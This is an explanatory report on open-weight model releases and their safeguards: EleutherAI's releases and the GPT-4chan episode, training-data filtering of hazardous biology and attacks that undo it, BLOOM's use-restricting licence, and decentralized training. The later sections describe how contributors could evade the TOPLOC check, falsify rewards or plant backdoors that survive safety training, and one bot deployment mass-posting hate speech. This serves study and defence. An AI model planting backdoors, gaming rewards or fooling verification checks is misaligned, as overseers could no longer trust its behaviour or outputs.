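Members started the main training run for GPT-NeoX-20B after final readiness checks, once nobody objected. In early February 2022 they announced the finished 20-billion-parameter model and promised to release the weights a week later. EleutherAI's history of its second year describes that week as "a mad dash of writing, benchmarking, and analysis" and says the group was stuck with the date whether or not it was ready. The history does not mention a safety review at this stage or anyone responsible for stopping a release.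 Members had debated the risks at length, but they had settled the question of release in principle long before they had this model to examine.

Volunteers were hard to keep. Gao joined OpenAI, as did Ben Wang, who had announced GPT-J's release to the group. Leahy founded Conjecture, an AI safety company where, as EleutherAI half-jokingly put it, he could legally force employees not to share dangerous ideas. Biderman concluded that the group could not keep teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. In early 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute, and The Decoder reported that 20 scientists could work for it full time. By late 2026 it had 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, and there was still little distinction between these groups on its Discord server.

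### The 2021 case for release

EleutherAI defended its plans in a 2021 post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* Its members argued that some important safety research was impossible without access to a large model's weights, especially into how the model works internally. Some abilities worth studying also appear only in larger models. GPT-3 had existed for a year without causing a catastrophe, so they were confident that a model of similar size would not endanger the world. They wanted outsiders to start the research before more dangerous models arrived.

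EleutherAI offered checkpoints of its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, saved partway through training, to anyone who asked, but by the end of 2022 it had not received a single serious request. Researchers responded faster to Pythia, a family of smaller models that EleutherAI designed for studying how models develop during training. Within a week of Pythia's release that December, two papers had cited it and a dozen people had written to express their excitement.

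EleutherAI was right that a model of GPT-3's size would not end the world, though this was a very low standard of safety. It also said in a post that it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, since nobody could know what it might do. That is 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, and the post had no rule for the models in between. Size was also a crude measure, because GPT-NeoX-20B kept improving without gaining any parameters when EleutherAI began a second pass through its training text.

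EleutherAI also argued in the post that secrecy was futile. It believed OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed how simple the method was. Any well-funded group could copy it, and several companies and laboratories already had. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought nobody could keep the technology from them.

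Large models spread quickly. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model when it came out, but by the end of 2022 it was tied with two others for sixth, and the largest was the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI's claim that just about anyone could build such a model if volunteers could is less convincing, because the group needed about 20 months after the GPT-3 paper to release a model roughly a ninth of GPT-3's size. The later releases are also imperfect evidence that others would have released large models without EleutherAI, because its members contributed to some of them, including BigScience's BLOOM.

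A more serious weakness is that the argument considers only people who can train a large model themselves, when many more can fine-tune one that someone else has published.

The post's remaining argument was about propaganda and other attacks on public debate. EleutherAI compared language models to Photoshop and argued that society had to study the new tool and develop defences, since restricting it would do nothing about troll farms and other existing threats. A year later, somebody used GPT-J to post large amounts of hate speech on a forum.

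### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher who later worked on Open Assistant, published a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J on 3.3 million threads from the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022). Racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts are common there, and the model learned to write similar ones. Kilcher then had bots pose as people and post its output on the same board. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, Andrey Kurenkov reported in The Gradient in 2022. Users were confused at first, but soon realised from the number of posts that a bot was writing them.

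Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, with a warning that it was very likely to produce offensive text. He had contacted the company beforehand, but its feature for restricting access was not ready. After the AI safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner and others objected, staff rushed out a first version of the feature and soon disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate" and wrote that the company would probably have discouraged it if Kilcher had asked, according to Fortune (2022).

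On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and hundreds of researchers and developers signed it. They wrote that Kilcher had undermined responsible AI science and that "his actions deserve censure", as quoted in AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* objected to a condemnation letter against one independent researcher as "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned.

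Kilcher's main defence concerned marginal risk. In the model's Hugging Face discussion thread, he asked Oakden-Rayner for a concrete harm that would not have been possible with GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple database of swear words. Kurenkov replied that a model already tuned to produce hate speech saves work for anyone who wants to build a hateful bot, and that the lack of a documented victim after a few days proved very little. He accepted that researchers could use the model to improve hate-speech detection, but pointed out that Kilcher could have given it to them on request, as he did with the logs of the bots' conversations.

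If Kilcher was right that GPT-J could already do the same harm, the release that mattered was EleutherAI's. The case shows that publishing the weights helped someone with a few months to spare, who did not have to train a large model from scratch. It does not refute EleutherAI's claim about the most dangerous 1%, because a stunt on 4chan is far from the worst thing anyone could do with a language model. 4chan eventually blocked Kilcher's bots, but only after they had posted on a large scale.

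Hugging Face could remove Kilcher's upload, but EleutherAI could not recall or monitor the copies of GPT-J that people had already downloaded. It had also released GPT-J without restrictions on use like those in BigScience's licence for BLOOM. The 4chan dataset was public too, so anyone with the skill could repeat the fine-tuning.

EleutherAI could still publish warnings and corrections, but these did not reach everyone. It once mistakenly announced that GPT-NeoX-20B did worse than a smaller rival on standard tests, and after correcting the error it still heard from people who believed the original statement. It had much more control over what went into its next models.

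### From the Pile to the Common Pile

EleutherAI trained all these early models on the Pile, a collection of about 886 gigabytes of text from 22 sources that it published on New Year's Day 2021. Gao, Biderman and their co-authors wrote in *The Pile* (2021) that they preferred to "document" rather than "eliminate" potentially concerning material, because what is suitable for training depends on what the model is for. They left out several datasets and, for the rest, measured profanity and recorded which words tended to appear alongside references to gender, religion and race. This information helps careful developers choose among the sources, but it doesn't help the people whose work or private details are in them.

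One source, Books3, contained many copyrighted books. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) credits it to Presser, on whose server EleutherAI's founders had first discussed the project. Documenting the books did not give anyone permission to copy them. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that rights holders later used US copyright law to force takedowns of the Pile. As with LAION-5B, takedowns could not affect private copies or models that people had already trained.

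To correct its earlier approach to training data, EleutherAI worked with universities, Hugging Face and other partners on the Common Pile. They accepted only text that was in the public domain or under a licence allowing anyone to use, change and share it. The dataset contains about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including government documents, old books, research papers and software.

The hardest part was checking that the licences were genuine. People often repost someone else's copyrighted work under an open licence they have no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". They rejected whole collections whose labels they did not trust. For web pages, they searched for licence notices and then manually checked the 1,000 sites that supplied the most text, because a notice might apply only to one picture on a page. They chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels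 by hand and transcribed over a million videos.

Kandpal and colleagues admit that some wrongly licensed text probably got through, and that authors who chose an open licence may never have considered AI training. Still, they vetted their data much more strictly than the Pile had been vetted, and this seems to have reduced the models' ability only modestly. The two 7-billion-parameter models they trained on the new data performed comparably to Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had used similar amounts of computing. Llama 2 was already two years old, so the comparison does not show that open text is enough to train a leading model.

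A licence check also does not detect dangerous information. A paper on making a virus more infectious can be free for anyone to copy, and the Common Pile includes a large amount of openly licensed medical research.

### Removing hazardous biology before training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether keeping hazardous biology out of a model's training data would make the model safer. Missing knowledge should be harder to restore than refusals are to remove, because an attacker has to find the material and train the model on it.

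The researchers used a language model to list about 6,000 terms common in papers on hazardous biology, then searched more than 400 million documents for them. Documents with only one listed term, such as a news story, stayed in the training data. Those with two or more could go to a small classifier, trained on examples that experts had labelled, which kept harmless biology and rejected the rest. The process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

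The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, identical except for the filtering. The "strong" filter discarded every document with two or more listed terms, between 8% and 10% of the total, without using the classifier. The "weak" filter did the same for most of the training but used the classifier in the final stage, so it kept more ordinary science.

The test used multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons, although the answers were not themselves dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original set, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models did little better than chance on the remaining questions.

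Filtering had little effect on general ability. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post reports that scores on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, did not drop notably with the weak filter and dropped slightly with the strong one. The paper's abstract, however, reports no observed loss in unrelated abilities.

To test resistance to tampering, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the kind of papers the filter was meant to remove. After 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the filtered models had improved but still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. The best existing alternative, which suppresses knowledge after training, failed after a little fine-tuning. It failed even after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

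Filtering did not stop a model from using hazardous text supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models scored close to chance, but with the right summary in the prompt they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. An agent that can search the web might find such text. The researchers note that a person with the same search tool could read the text directly, which limits how much the model adds. Combining filtering with the suppression method helped, but no model they tested withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

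Filtering toxic text out of the training data would not have been a reliable defence against GPT-4chan either. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without such text did not consistently resist later attempts to make them toxic. They suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts, which appear in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or hatred, which require no special knowledge.

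This study also departed from the Pile's policy of documenting material and leaving it in the dataset. EleutherAI published the models and the filtering code but withheld its dataset of filtered text as a precaution.

### Tests of filtering in 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026) later made filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which took out more of the unwanted knowledge for the same loss of useful ability. This method also worked better on larger models, at least up to the 1.8 billion parameters they tried.

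The protection may, however, cost little to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. They could restore the lost ability for at most about $80 of computing, even in their largest model. They also estimated that a fine-tuning attack like the one in the *Deep Ignorance* study would cost about $50 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text.

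At that second figure, computing costs would stop hardly anyone, although full recovery would cost more, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were still behind when the attack ended. O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this and put more hope in the difficulty of obtaining good data. The papers and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. A group that already had the data would not face this obstacle.

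EleutherAI had invited outsiders to try to break its models, and Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) did so in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. In a short test with a different attack, a filtered model reached 69.3% accuracy on the questions used for retraining, almost the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. On new questions it still trailed, with 54% against the unfiltered model's 60%. They concluded that filtering can be useful but does not by itself guarantee resistance to tampering. EleutherAI had promised this kind of research in 2021. Rosati and colleagues could check a safety claim on the models themselves because EleutherAI had published the weights of both the filtered and unfiltered versions.

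Another group has asked whether developers could use the text a filter removes to make a model harder to fine-tune on the same subject. *DETER* (November 2026) compares this approach with filtering. It measures how much fine-tuning on that subject a model needs to match one trained on unfiltered text.

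## BigScience and the BLOOM model

BigScience, a research workshop that ran from January 2021 to May 2022, built BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model about the size of GPT-3. Unlike EleutherAI, BigScience published its model's weights under a licence that forbids 13 kinds of use, and its members planned other safeguards before training it.

### A thousand members and a small core

The project grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the French public bodies that own and run the Jean Zay supercomputer. As Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) explain in *BigScience*, companies were training most large models in private, and the organisers wanted a wider range of people to help build and examine one. They won a public grant of computing time to train a model that other researchers could use. Before they had a model to test, they had therefore already decided to release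 it, as EleutherAI had with GPT-NeoX-20B.

More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the published work from 365 of them. Members joined working groups on subjects from engineering to law, and the number of groups grew from 10 to 30. The groups decided by consensus. Before going ahead, they were supposed to resolve the concerns of anyone directly affected by a decision or with relevant expertise. They did much of this in writing, because live meetings were difficult with members on so many continents.

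BigScience struggled to make decisions by consensus and still meet the deadlines set by its fixed slot on the supercomputer. When a deadline approached, Hugging Face often assigned its own resources, and two of its employees managed the programme. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without this help. BigScience never became a legal entity. That made it easier for volunteers to join without their employers' formal approval, but it left the project unable to pay them and later made its licence harder to enforce.

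Far fewer people trained the model than joined BigScience. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) credits 28 people with engineering work and 35 as major contributors to the whole project. Training took three and a half months on 384 graphics processors. An outsider who joined BigScience could influence the choice of text or comment on a design, but could not directly alter the weights.

### The charter and the training text

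Members drafted an ethical charter through fortnightly meetings and written comments, then adopted it through a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for the discussions. The charter separates lasting values, such as inclusivity, from replaceable values that serve them, such as working across disciplines. Akiki and colleagues describe it as a moral commitment and mention no test that a model had to pass before release. The charter had more practical effect on the choice of data and the licence terms.

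BigScience asked people who knew a language to choose sources for it, whereas LAION had gathered its data almost entirely by software. Three or more fluent speakers could add a language if they agreed to select the text and guide its processing. Machine Learning Tokyo, LatinX in AI and Masakhane, a community that works on African languages, helped run events to find sources. Together the participants identified 252 sources. Fluent speakers also adjusted the filters that removed spam and garbled text in each language.

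BigScience relied on its choice of sources, rather than these filters, to keep out unsuitable material. This was a weak safeguard for the 38% of the text that came from OSCAR, a collection drawn from the same web archive that LAION used. The project automatically removed personal details, such as social security numbers, only from the OSCAR text.

The finished collection had 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. English made up about 30% of it, and the whole Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili and Yoruba, about 0.02%. BLOOM translated very poorly between Swahili and Yoruba. Speakers had a say in how BigScience treated their languages, but they could not make up for how little text it had found.

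BigScience also planned an international network to govern the data. BigScience's *Data Governance* describes the plan, in which separate organisations would each host part of the collection for at least a year. Formal agreements would specify what others could do with it. BigScience could not fully set up the network before training began. Instead, its members asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission and kept the sources separate so that they could trace each one.

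BigScience documented the text collection used to train BLOOM and wrote a model card, a public description of the model's intended uses and limitations. But it published only 223 of the collection's 498 parts, because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the data's owners. Researchers could apply to join projects studying the rest. Outsiders could therefore audit less of this text than of LAION-5B, a drawback of handling other people's data more carefully.

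### What the licence forbids

BigScience put BLOOM's source code under an ordinary open-source licence and wrote a separate one for the model. The full text, in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, forbids these uses:

- breaking the law, or exploiting or harming minors;
- spreading falsehoods or personal information to harm people;
- publishing text without disclosing that a machine wrote it;
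- harassment and impersonation;
- fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights;
- discrimination based on legally protected characteristics, or on a person's behaviour or personality;
- manipulating vulnerable groups in harmful ways;
- medical advice and the interpretation of medical results;
- producing information for use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes.

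The list does not mention weapons or malicious software, although the ban on breaking the law would cover many such cases. The list also rules out some helpful uses. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion opened by yjernite, one user raised a serious concern about the disclosure rule, which applies "in any context". Read literally, the rule covers a shop that uses BLOOM to translate a window notice.

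### A company breaks the rules

A company that fine-tuned BLOOM to explain blood-test results and sold the service to patients on a website would break the model's licence, even if every explanation were correct. The licence also covers models derived from BLOOM, including any trained on its output to perform similarly, so fine-tuning does not avoid the ban. Offering the model online counts as distribution, so the company would have to put the same restrictions into an enforceable agreement with its customers, which would forbid them to use the service they had bought.

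The company could ask for an exception. BigScience's guidance allows one if a developer has modified the model to avoid the harm in question, according to The Turing Way's *Machine Learning Model Licenses*. But it is unclear who could grant it, because the licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor.

The same problem would arise in court. BigScience probably could not sue in its own name because it was not a legal entity. A contributor or Hugging Face might try, but would first have to show that they held rights in the model. Victims of misuse might also have no case under the licence. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) gives the example, under a later version of the licence, of someone using a company's modified model for harassment. It was uncertain whether the victim, BigScience or the company could act.

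Somebody would also have to discover the breach. The licence does not require users to register or report what they do, and patients would see only a website. An employee, a customer or the company's own advertising would probably have to reveal it. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, call tools for detecting violations "severely lacking". Software can find a licensed model inside a program, but it is much worse at detecting what people use the program for.

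The licence would be hard to enforce in court. It calls its copyright permission "irrevocable" and has no clause that ends the permission after a forbidden use. A claimant could reply that the permission was always subject to the restrictions, but this argument requires copyright in the weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that model weights are largely not copyrightable. The question was still unsettled in August 2026, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Without copyright, a claim for breach of contract might still be possible, but only against people who had agreed to the terms. BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, but this is of little help once a company has its own copy.

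Henderson and Lemley found that no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction over terms like these, although some companies had suspended users' accounts. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the owners of websites that misused open image models, but under California business law. According to McDuff and colleagues, no court had tested this kind of restriction as of May 2025.

### How far the licence spread, and whether users kept to it

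Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) became popular largely through the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI adapted BLOOM's licence for it, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes, and BigScience published a general version that anyone could apply to a model. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) counted licences on Hugging Face. RAILs covered 1% of licensed models in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% (41,700 models) in January 2024. Image generators were the most common type among them. RAILs ranked only fourth by downloads.

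By May 2025 the share had fallen to 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models. That was still about 79,000 models, nearly twice the earlier number, but most new developers were choosing other licences. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) put the share of licences written specifically for machine learning at 19% that April. The two teams may have grouped licences differently, but both figures are below the 24% of early 2024.

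Jewitt and colleagues also checked whether the restrictions reached applications built with the models. Only 0.4% of applications using a model with a machine-learning licence kept a licence of that kind. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study of popular models that disclosed their training data, put the figure at 4.2%. One of those models was StarCoder, from BigScience's successor project BigCode. Of 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped the machine-learning licence.

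Both studies measured only labels, not forbidden use. A developer who drops the label may still use the model harmlessly. BLOOM's licence lets developers release their own modifications under different terms if they pass on the restrictions, so a different label does not always prove a breach. Still, someone who downloads one of those 314 applications will probably never learn that the restrictions exist.

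Developers also neglect the much easier duties of permissive licences, which typically require them to include the licence text and a copyright notice. The 2026 audit *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* examined 462 permissively licensed models and datasets from major organisations, including Google and Microsoft, and found that only seven included both. A licence that depends on every later user reading and repeating 13 restrictions was unlikely to be followed more closely.

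### Is BLOOM open source?

BLOOM is not open source by the usual definition, which includes the freedom to run software for any purpose, because its licence prohibits some uses. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, lists the licence as "Proprietary Free". A participant in the forum discussion *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* was more sympathetic, arguing that the licence mainly affected that one freedom, since BigScience had shared enough of its code and method for anyone with enough computing power to train a similar model.

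BigScience replied that openness and responsible use are "not mutually exclusive", in a statement collected in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It pointed out that an open-source licence does nothing to make people use software responsibly. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, it also insisted that BLOOM was open because anyone could redistribute it and publish modified versions. This is a fair defence of restricting BLOOM, but BigScience uses "open" more loosely than its critics do.

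Several developers have since moved towards fewer restrictions. DeepSeek put use limits on its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. The makers of the text dataset Dolma also dropped their use limits. Stable Diffusion switched to an open-source licence but later returned to a RAIL. McDuff and colleagues attribute such hesitation partly to the lack of standard wording and court decisions. A new engineering standard may help with the wording.

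By 2026 the RAIL was an established licence, though only a minority of projects chose it, and its restrictions rarely carried over to the final application. Some lawmakers have tried to give licence terms the force of law. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Henderson and Lemley would go further and forbid certain uses of AI by statute instead of through private licences.

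### What the bias test measured

Le Scao and colleagues tested BLOOM for social bias on 1,677 pairs of sentences in English and French. In each pair, one sentence expressed a stereotype, such as "Women can't drive", and the other replaced the group with a different one. The researchers prompted BLOOM to choose the more likely or realistic sentence. A score of 50% meant no overall preference, and BLOOM scored 49.8% in English and 50.6% in French. The English score furthest from 50% was for religion, at 53.8%.

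Le Scao and colleagues took this as a sign of limited bias, but warned that the test covered only two languages and could not represent every use. However, a model that picked answers at random would also score about 50%. On several standard English tests with similar prompts, BLOOM's average results were close to chance, so its balanced answers may partly reflect random guessing.

### Why BLOOM has no known record of serious harm

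People could have used BLOOM to cause some kinds of harm. The GPT-4chan bots had run on the much smaller GPT-J a month before BLOOM's release, and BigScience published versions of BLOOM small enough to use in the same way. Such bots would have broken BLOOM's rule on disclosing machine-written text, but anyone planning them could have used GPT-J instead, which was already available and had no such rule.

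The full model was also expensive to run. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 350 gigabytes and need at least five of the 80-gigabyte processors that trained it. It was much worse at programming than OpenAI's specialised Codex models. Most people looking for a tool to misuse had cheaper or better options. Low use is an inference, because there are no good figures for how many people used BLOOM, but it is a more likely explanation than compliance with a licence that nobody was policing.

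Stable Diffusion is the best available comparison for BLOOM, because its licence was based on BLOOM's and it attracted far more developers. Its terms would forbid sexual images of people made without their consent, yet Henderson and Lemley report that many users made such images and that no developer sued them. The cases David Thiel describes, of sexual images of schoolchildren, also involved models built on Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's restrictions did not protect people once the model was popular and easy to misuse, so BLOOM's clean record is poor evidence that its own similar restrictions worked.

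## Models trained on computers lent by strangers

BigScience's volunteers could choose text for BLOOM, but only a small team with a supercomputer could change its weights. Since 2024, other developers have trained language models over the internet on computers owned by many different people, so a stranger's computer can directly change a model's weights.

### How scattered computers train one model

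In a data centre, processors normally combine their results after every training step, which requires much faster connections than the ordinary internet provides. Participants training a model over the internet instead work alone for a while before combining results. As Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues explain in *Covenant-72B* (2026), every participant in their project began each round with an identical copy of the model. Each trained it for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, on an assigned portion of text, then calculated how far each weight had moved and uploaded a heavily compressed record of the changes. All participants downloaded the same set of records, averaged them and applied the result, so they began the next round with identical copies.

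If one weight starts at 0.50 and three participants move it to 0.53, 0.52 and 0.48, the average change is +0.01, so the next round starts at 0.51. Merging the changes this way took about 70 seconds a round for Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights. An earlier project, INTELLECT-1, needed more than eight minutes for a model a seventh of the size.

Strangers also need a reason to take part. Covenant-72B's participants earned cryptocurrency through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded the network in 2019, and its currency had a market value of $2.7 billion in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). INTELLECT-2's developers thanked 18 contributors, most of them by online nickname.

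### Who could join

The company Prime Intellect accepted only approved participants for INTELLECT-1, which it released in November 2024. The following spring, it opened part of the work on INTELLECT-2 to anyone. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe in *INTELLECT-2* how they improved an existing model, QwQ-32B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Strangers' computers generated the attempts, and the company's trusted machines used those attempts to update the model's weights. The strangers' machines did about four and a half times as much computing as the trusted ones.

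The people who lent those machines also took a risk, because their computers ran code that the model had written. The code ran in a sandbox, which Jaghouar and colleagues thought was enough for simple programming exercises, but they said that harder tasks would need stronger isolation.

*INTELLECT-3* reports that Prime Intellect trained its next and largest model for two months on a single cluster of 512 processors. As of June 2026, the latest project on the company's blog to use a crowd's computers was SYNTHETIC-2, a collection of four million worked solutions from July 2025. By October 2026 the company was promoting a programming agent that people had downloaded more than 300,000 times since August (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026, *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust*).

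Nous Research built a network called Psyche, which coordinates training through the Solana blockchain. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), many of its researchers at first opposed using a blockchain. In *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, Nous Research promised to let anyone join eventually, but said it would screen computer owners during the test phase. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues still classed Psyche's first large model, Consilience, as restricted to approved participants. They tested a version of it on MMLU, where it scored 24.2%, about what random guessing would score on four-option questions. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research presents the run as proof that the method works at this scale, and announces plans to use the network to train a stronger existing model from ByteDance.

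Bittensor has gone furthest in opening training to strangers. It consists of "subnets", each paying for a different kind of work. By mid-2025, participants on subnet 9 had developed models of up to 14 billion parameters, according to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025). *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) reports a smaller model that people trained on subnet 3 without registration or approval. Covenant-72B followed on the same subnet in 2026, with at least 70 participants over the whole run and no more than 20 contributing to any round.

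Covenant AI, the company behind that model, left Bittensor in April 2026 after a dispute with Steeves. Teutonic, which replaced it on subnet 3, is a competition and does not merge participants' updates. Each participant trains a copy of the leading model. If a copy predicts text better than the leader, it becomes the new leader and its trainer earns the whole reward. TAO Daily, a publication for Bittensor enthusiasts, quoted Steeves promising to train a model with a trillion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I* describes a model with 10 billion parameters, produced through 2,163 contests between June and August 2026.

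| Model | Date | Parameters | Whose computers | Could anyone join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 machines at once | No |
| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025 | 32 billion | 18 credited contributors, plus a trusted cluster | Yes, to generate answers |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | Screened providers | No |
| INTELLECT-3 | November 2025 | 106 billion | One cluster | No |
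| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | At least 70 participants | Yes |
| Teutonic-I | August 2026 | 10 billion | Competing participants | Yes |

### How TOPLOC checks a stranger's work

Someone paid per answer could cut costs by secretly running a smaller model. Prime Intellect designed a check called TOPLOC to catch this and used it for INTELLECT-2. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) explains how the check works.

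Before a language model picks each token, its last layer produces a list of numbers (4,096 in the smallest model tested). These numbers depend on the model's weights and all the text so far, so they work like a fingerprint. Every 32 tokens, the worker's software packs the 128 largest numbers and their positions into a 258-byte code. The worker submits these codes with the answer and cannot change them later.

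A trusted machine, the verifier, runs the correct model over the finished text and recomputes the same numbers. The worker had to produce the text one token at a time, but the verifier can process it all at once, so checking is up to 100 times faster than generating. The verifier can save more time by checking only a random sample of answers, since workers do not know which ones it will pick.

The two sets of numbers rarely match exactly because processors round differently. TOPLOC therefore tolerates small differences and uses the largest numbers, which rounding affects least. A computer stores each number as a scale and a string of digits, much like scientific notation. The verifier rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in scale, or if the digits of the others differ too much on average.

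In the tests, honest work produced at most 28 mismatches in scale, even when the worker and the verifier used different processors. Secretly adding a short instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. TOPLOC therefore accepted all the honest work and rejected all the altered work in the settings Ong and colleagues tested. Creating the codes slowed INTELLECT-2's workers by about 1%.

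Ong and colleagues chose the limits after studying the errors in the same experiments, so the perfect score does not come from an independent test, although the gap between 28 and 67 is reassuringly wide. They also warned that TOPLOC might miss a minor change to the prompt or a little extra training of the model. More seriously, a worker could have a model that needs less compute write the answer, then run the correct model over it once to get valid codes.

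Jaghouar and colleagues added a check for this trick. It measures how likely the correct model would have been to choose each token, because text from another model contains more tokens that the correct model would rarely choose. They also assigned the problems so that workers could not pick easy ones, and checked that nobody had cut an answer short to save computation. Workers who failed a check lost money and their place in the run.

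All this shows that a particular model probably wrote a particular answer, but not that the model is safe. A dangerous model will pass every time if the worker runs it faithfully. INTELLECT-2's training rewarded correct answers in mathematics and programming, at a requested length, but did not reward refusing dangerous requests. If the training also made the model refuse fewer of these requests, a risk that Tse and colleagues note, TOPLOC could not have detected the change, because the workers would still have run every computation faithfully.

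### Poisoned contributions

A participant might also want to change the model rather than save money. They could poison the shared model by contributing work that teaches it something harmful. This may create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the prompt.

During INTELLECT-2's training, the workers' computers reported the reward for each answer. The developers checked that each reward was within the permitted range, but none of the checks they describe recalculates it, so a dishonest worker might have been able to mark wrong answers as right.

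Covenant-72B's participants had more direct influence because they submitted changes to the weights. In every round, a program called Gauntlet scored a sample of these changes by measuring how well the model predicted some text before and after applying them. It also reduced unusually large changes so that no participant could dominate the average. These checks should catch useless or clumsy work. But a change could improve predictions of ordinary text and also plant a backdoor, which the test would miss unless the test text happened to contain the trigger.

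Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, tested such an attack on a system that splits the model's layers among the participants. Their attacker controlled only one middle section of the model, and not the training data, but still planted a backdoor. After the researchers gave the finished model safety training, the backdoor still worked in 60% of cases. That figure does not apply directly to INTELLECT-2 or Covenant-72B, where each participant had the whole model, but it is a good reason not to rely on safety training to remove whatever strangers put in earlier.

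Participants who exchange only written answers can also do damage. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) demonstrates such attacks on a system in which everyone trains on everyone else's answers, and proposes two defences that completely blocked one class of these attacks. There is no public evidence that anyone has poisoned the models in the table, but a well-made backdoor would be hard to notice.

### Gaming the rewards

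There is little evidence of people cheating for money. Gauntlet gave a negative score to participants whose changes helped more with other people's text than with their own, a sign that they had copied someone else's work. On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes in each round and Gauntlet accepted 16.9. The difference includes poor work and submissions excluded by the limit of 20 per round, and Lidin and colleagues do not report suspected copying separately, so it does not show how many people cheated.

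On its *Pre-Training* page, Macrocosmos, the company that runs subnet 9, advertises a post about participants' "trick-or-treat tactics". This suggests that some participants were looking for ways around the rules, but it doesn't show how much they gained.

Teutonic paid only the winner, which gave people a strong incentive to tune their models to the contest. The lead changed 203 times, but Dendrite Holdings names the 191st leader as the best. If the numbering is consecutive, a dozen later models won their contests without being better overall, which luck could explain as well as gaming.

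### Safety tests and the power to stop

None of these projects appears to have published a safety evaluation or held back a model because of its risks. The reports on INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B give results for abilities such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, but not for dangerous knowledge or refusals. Covenant AI published even the partly trained versions of its model under a permissive licence.

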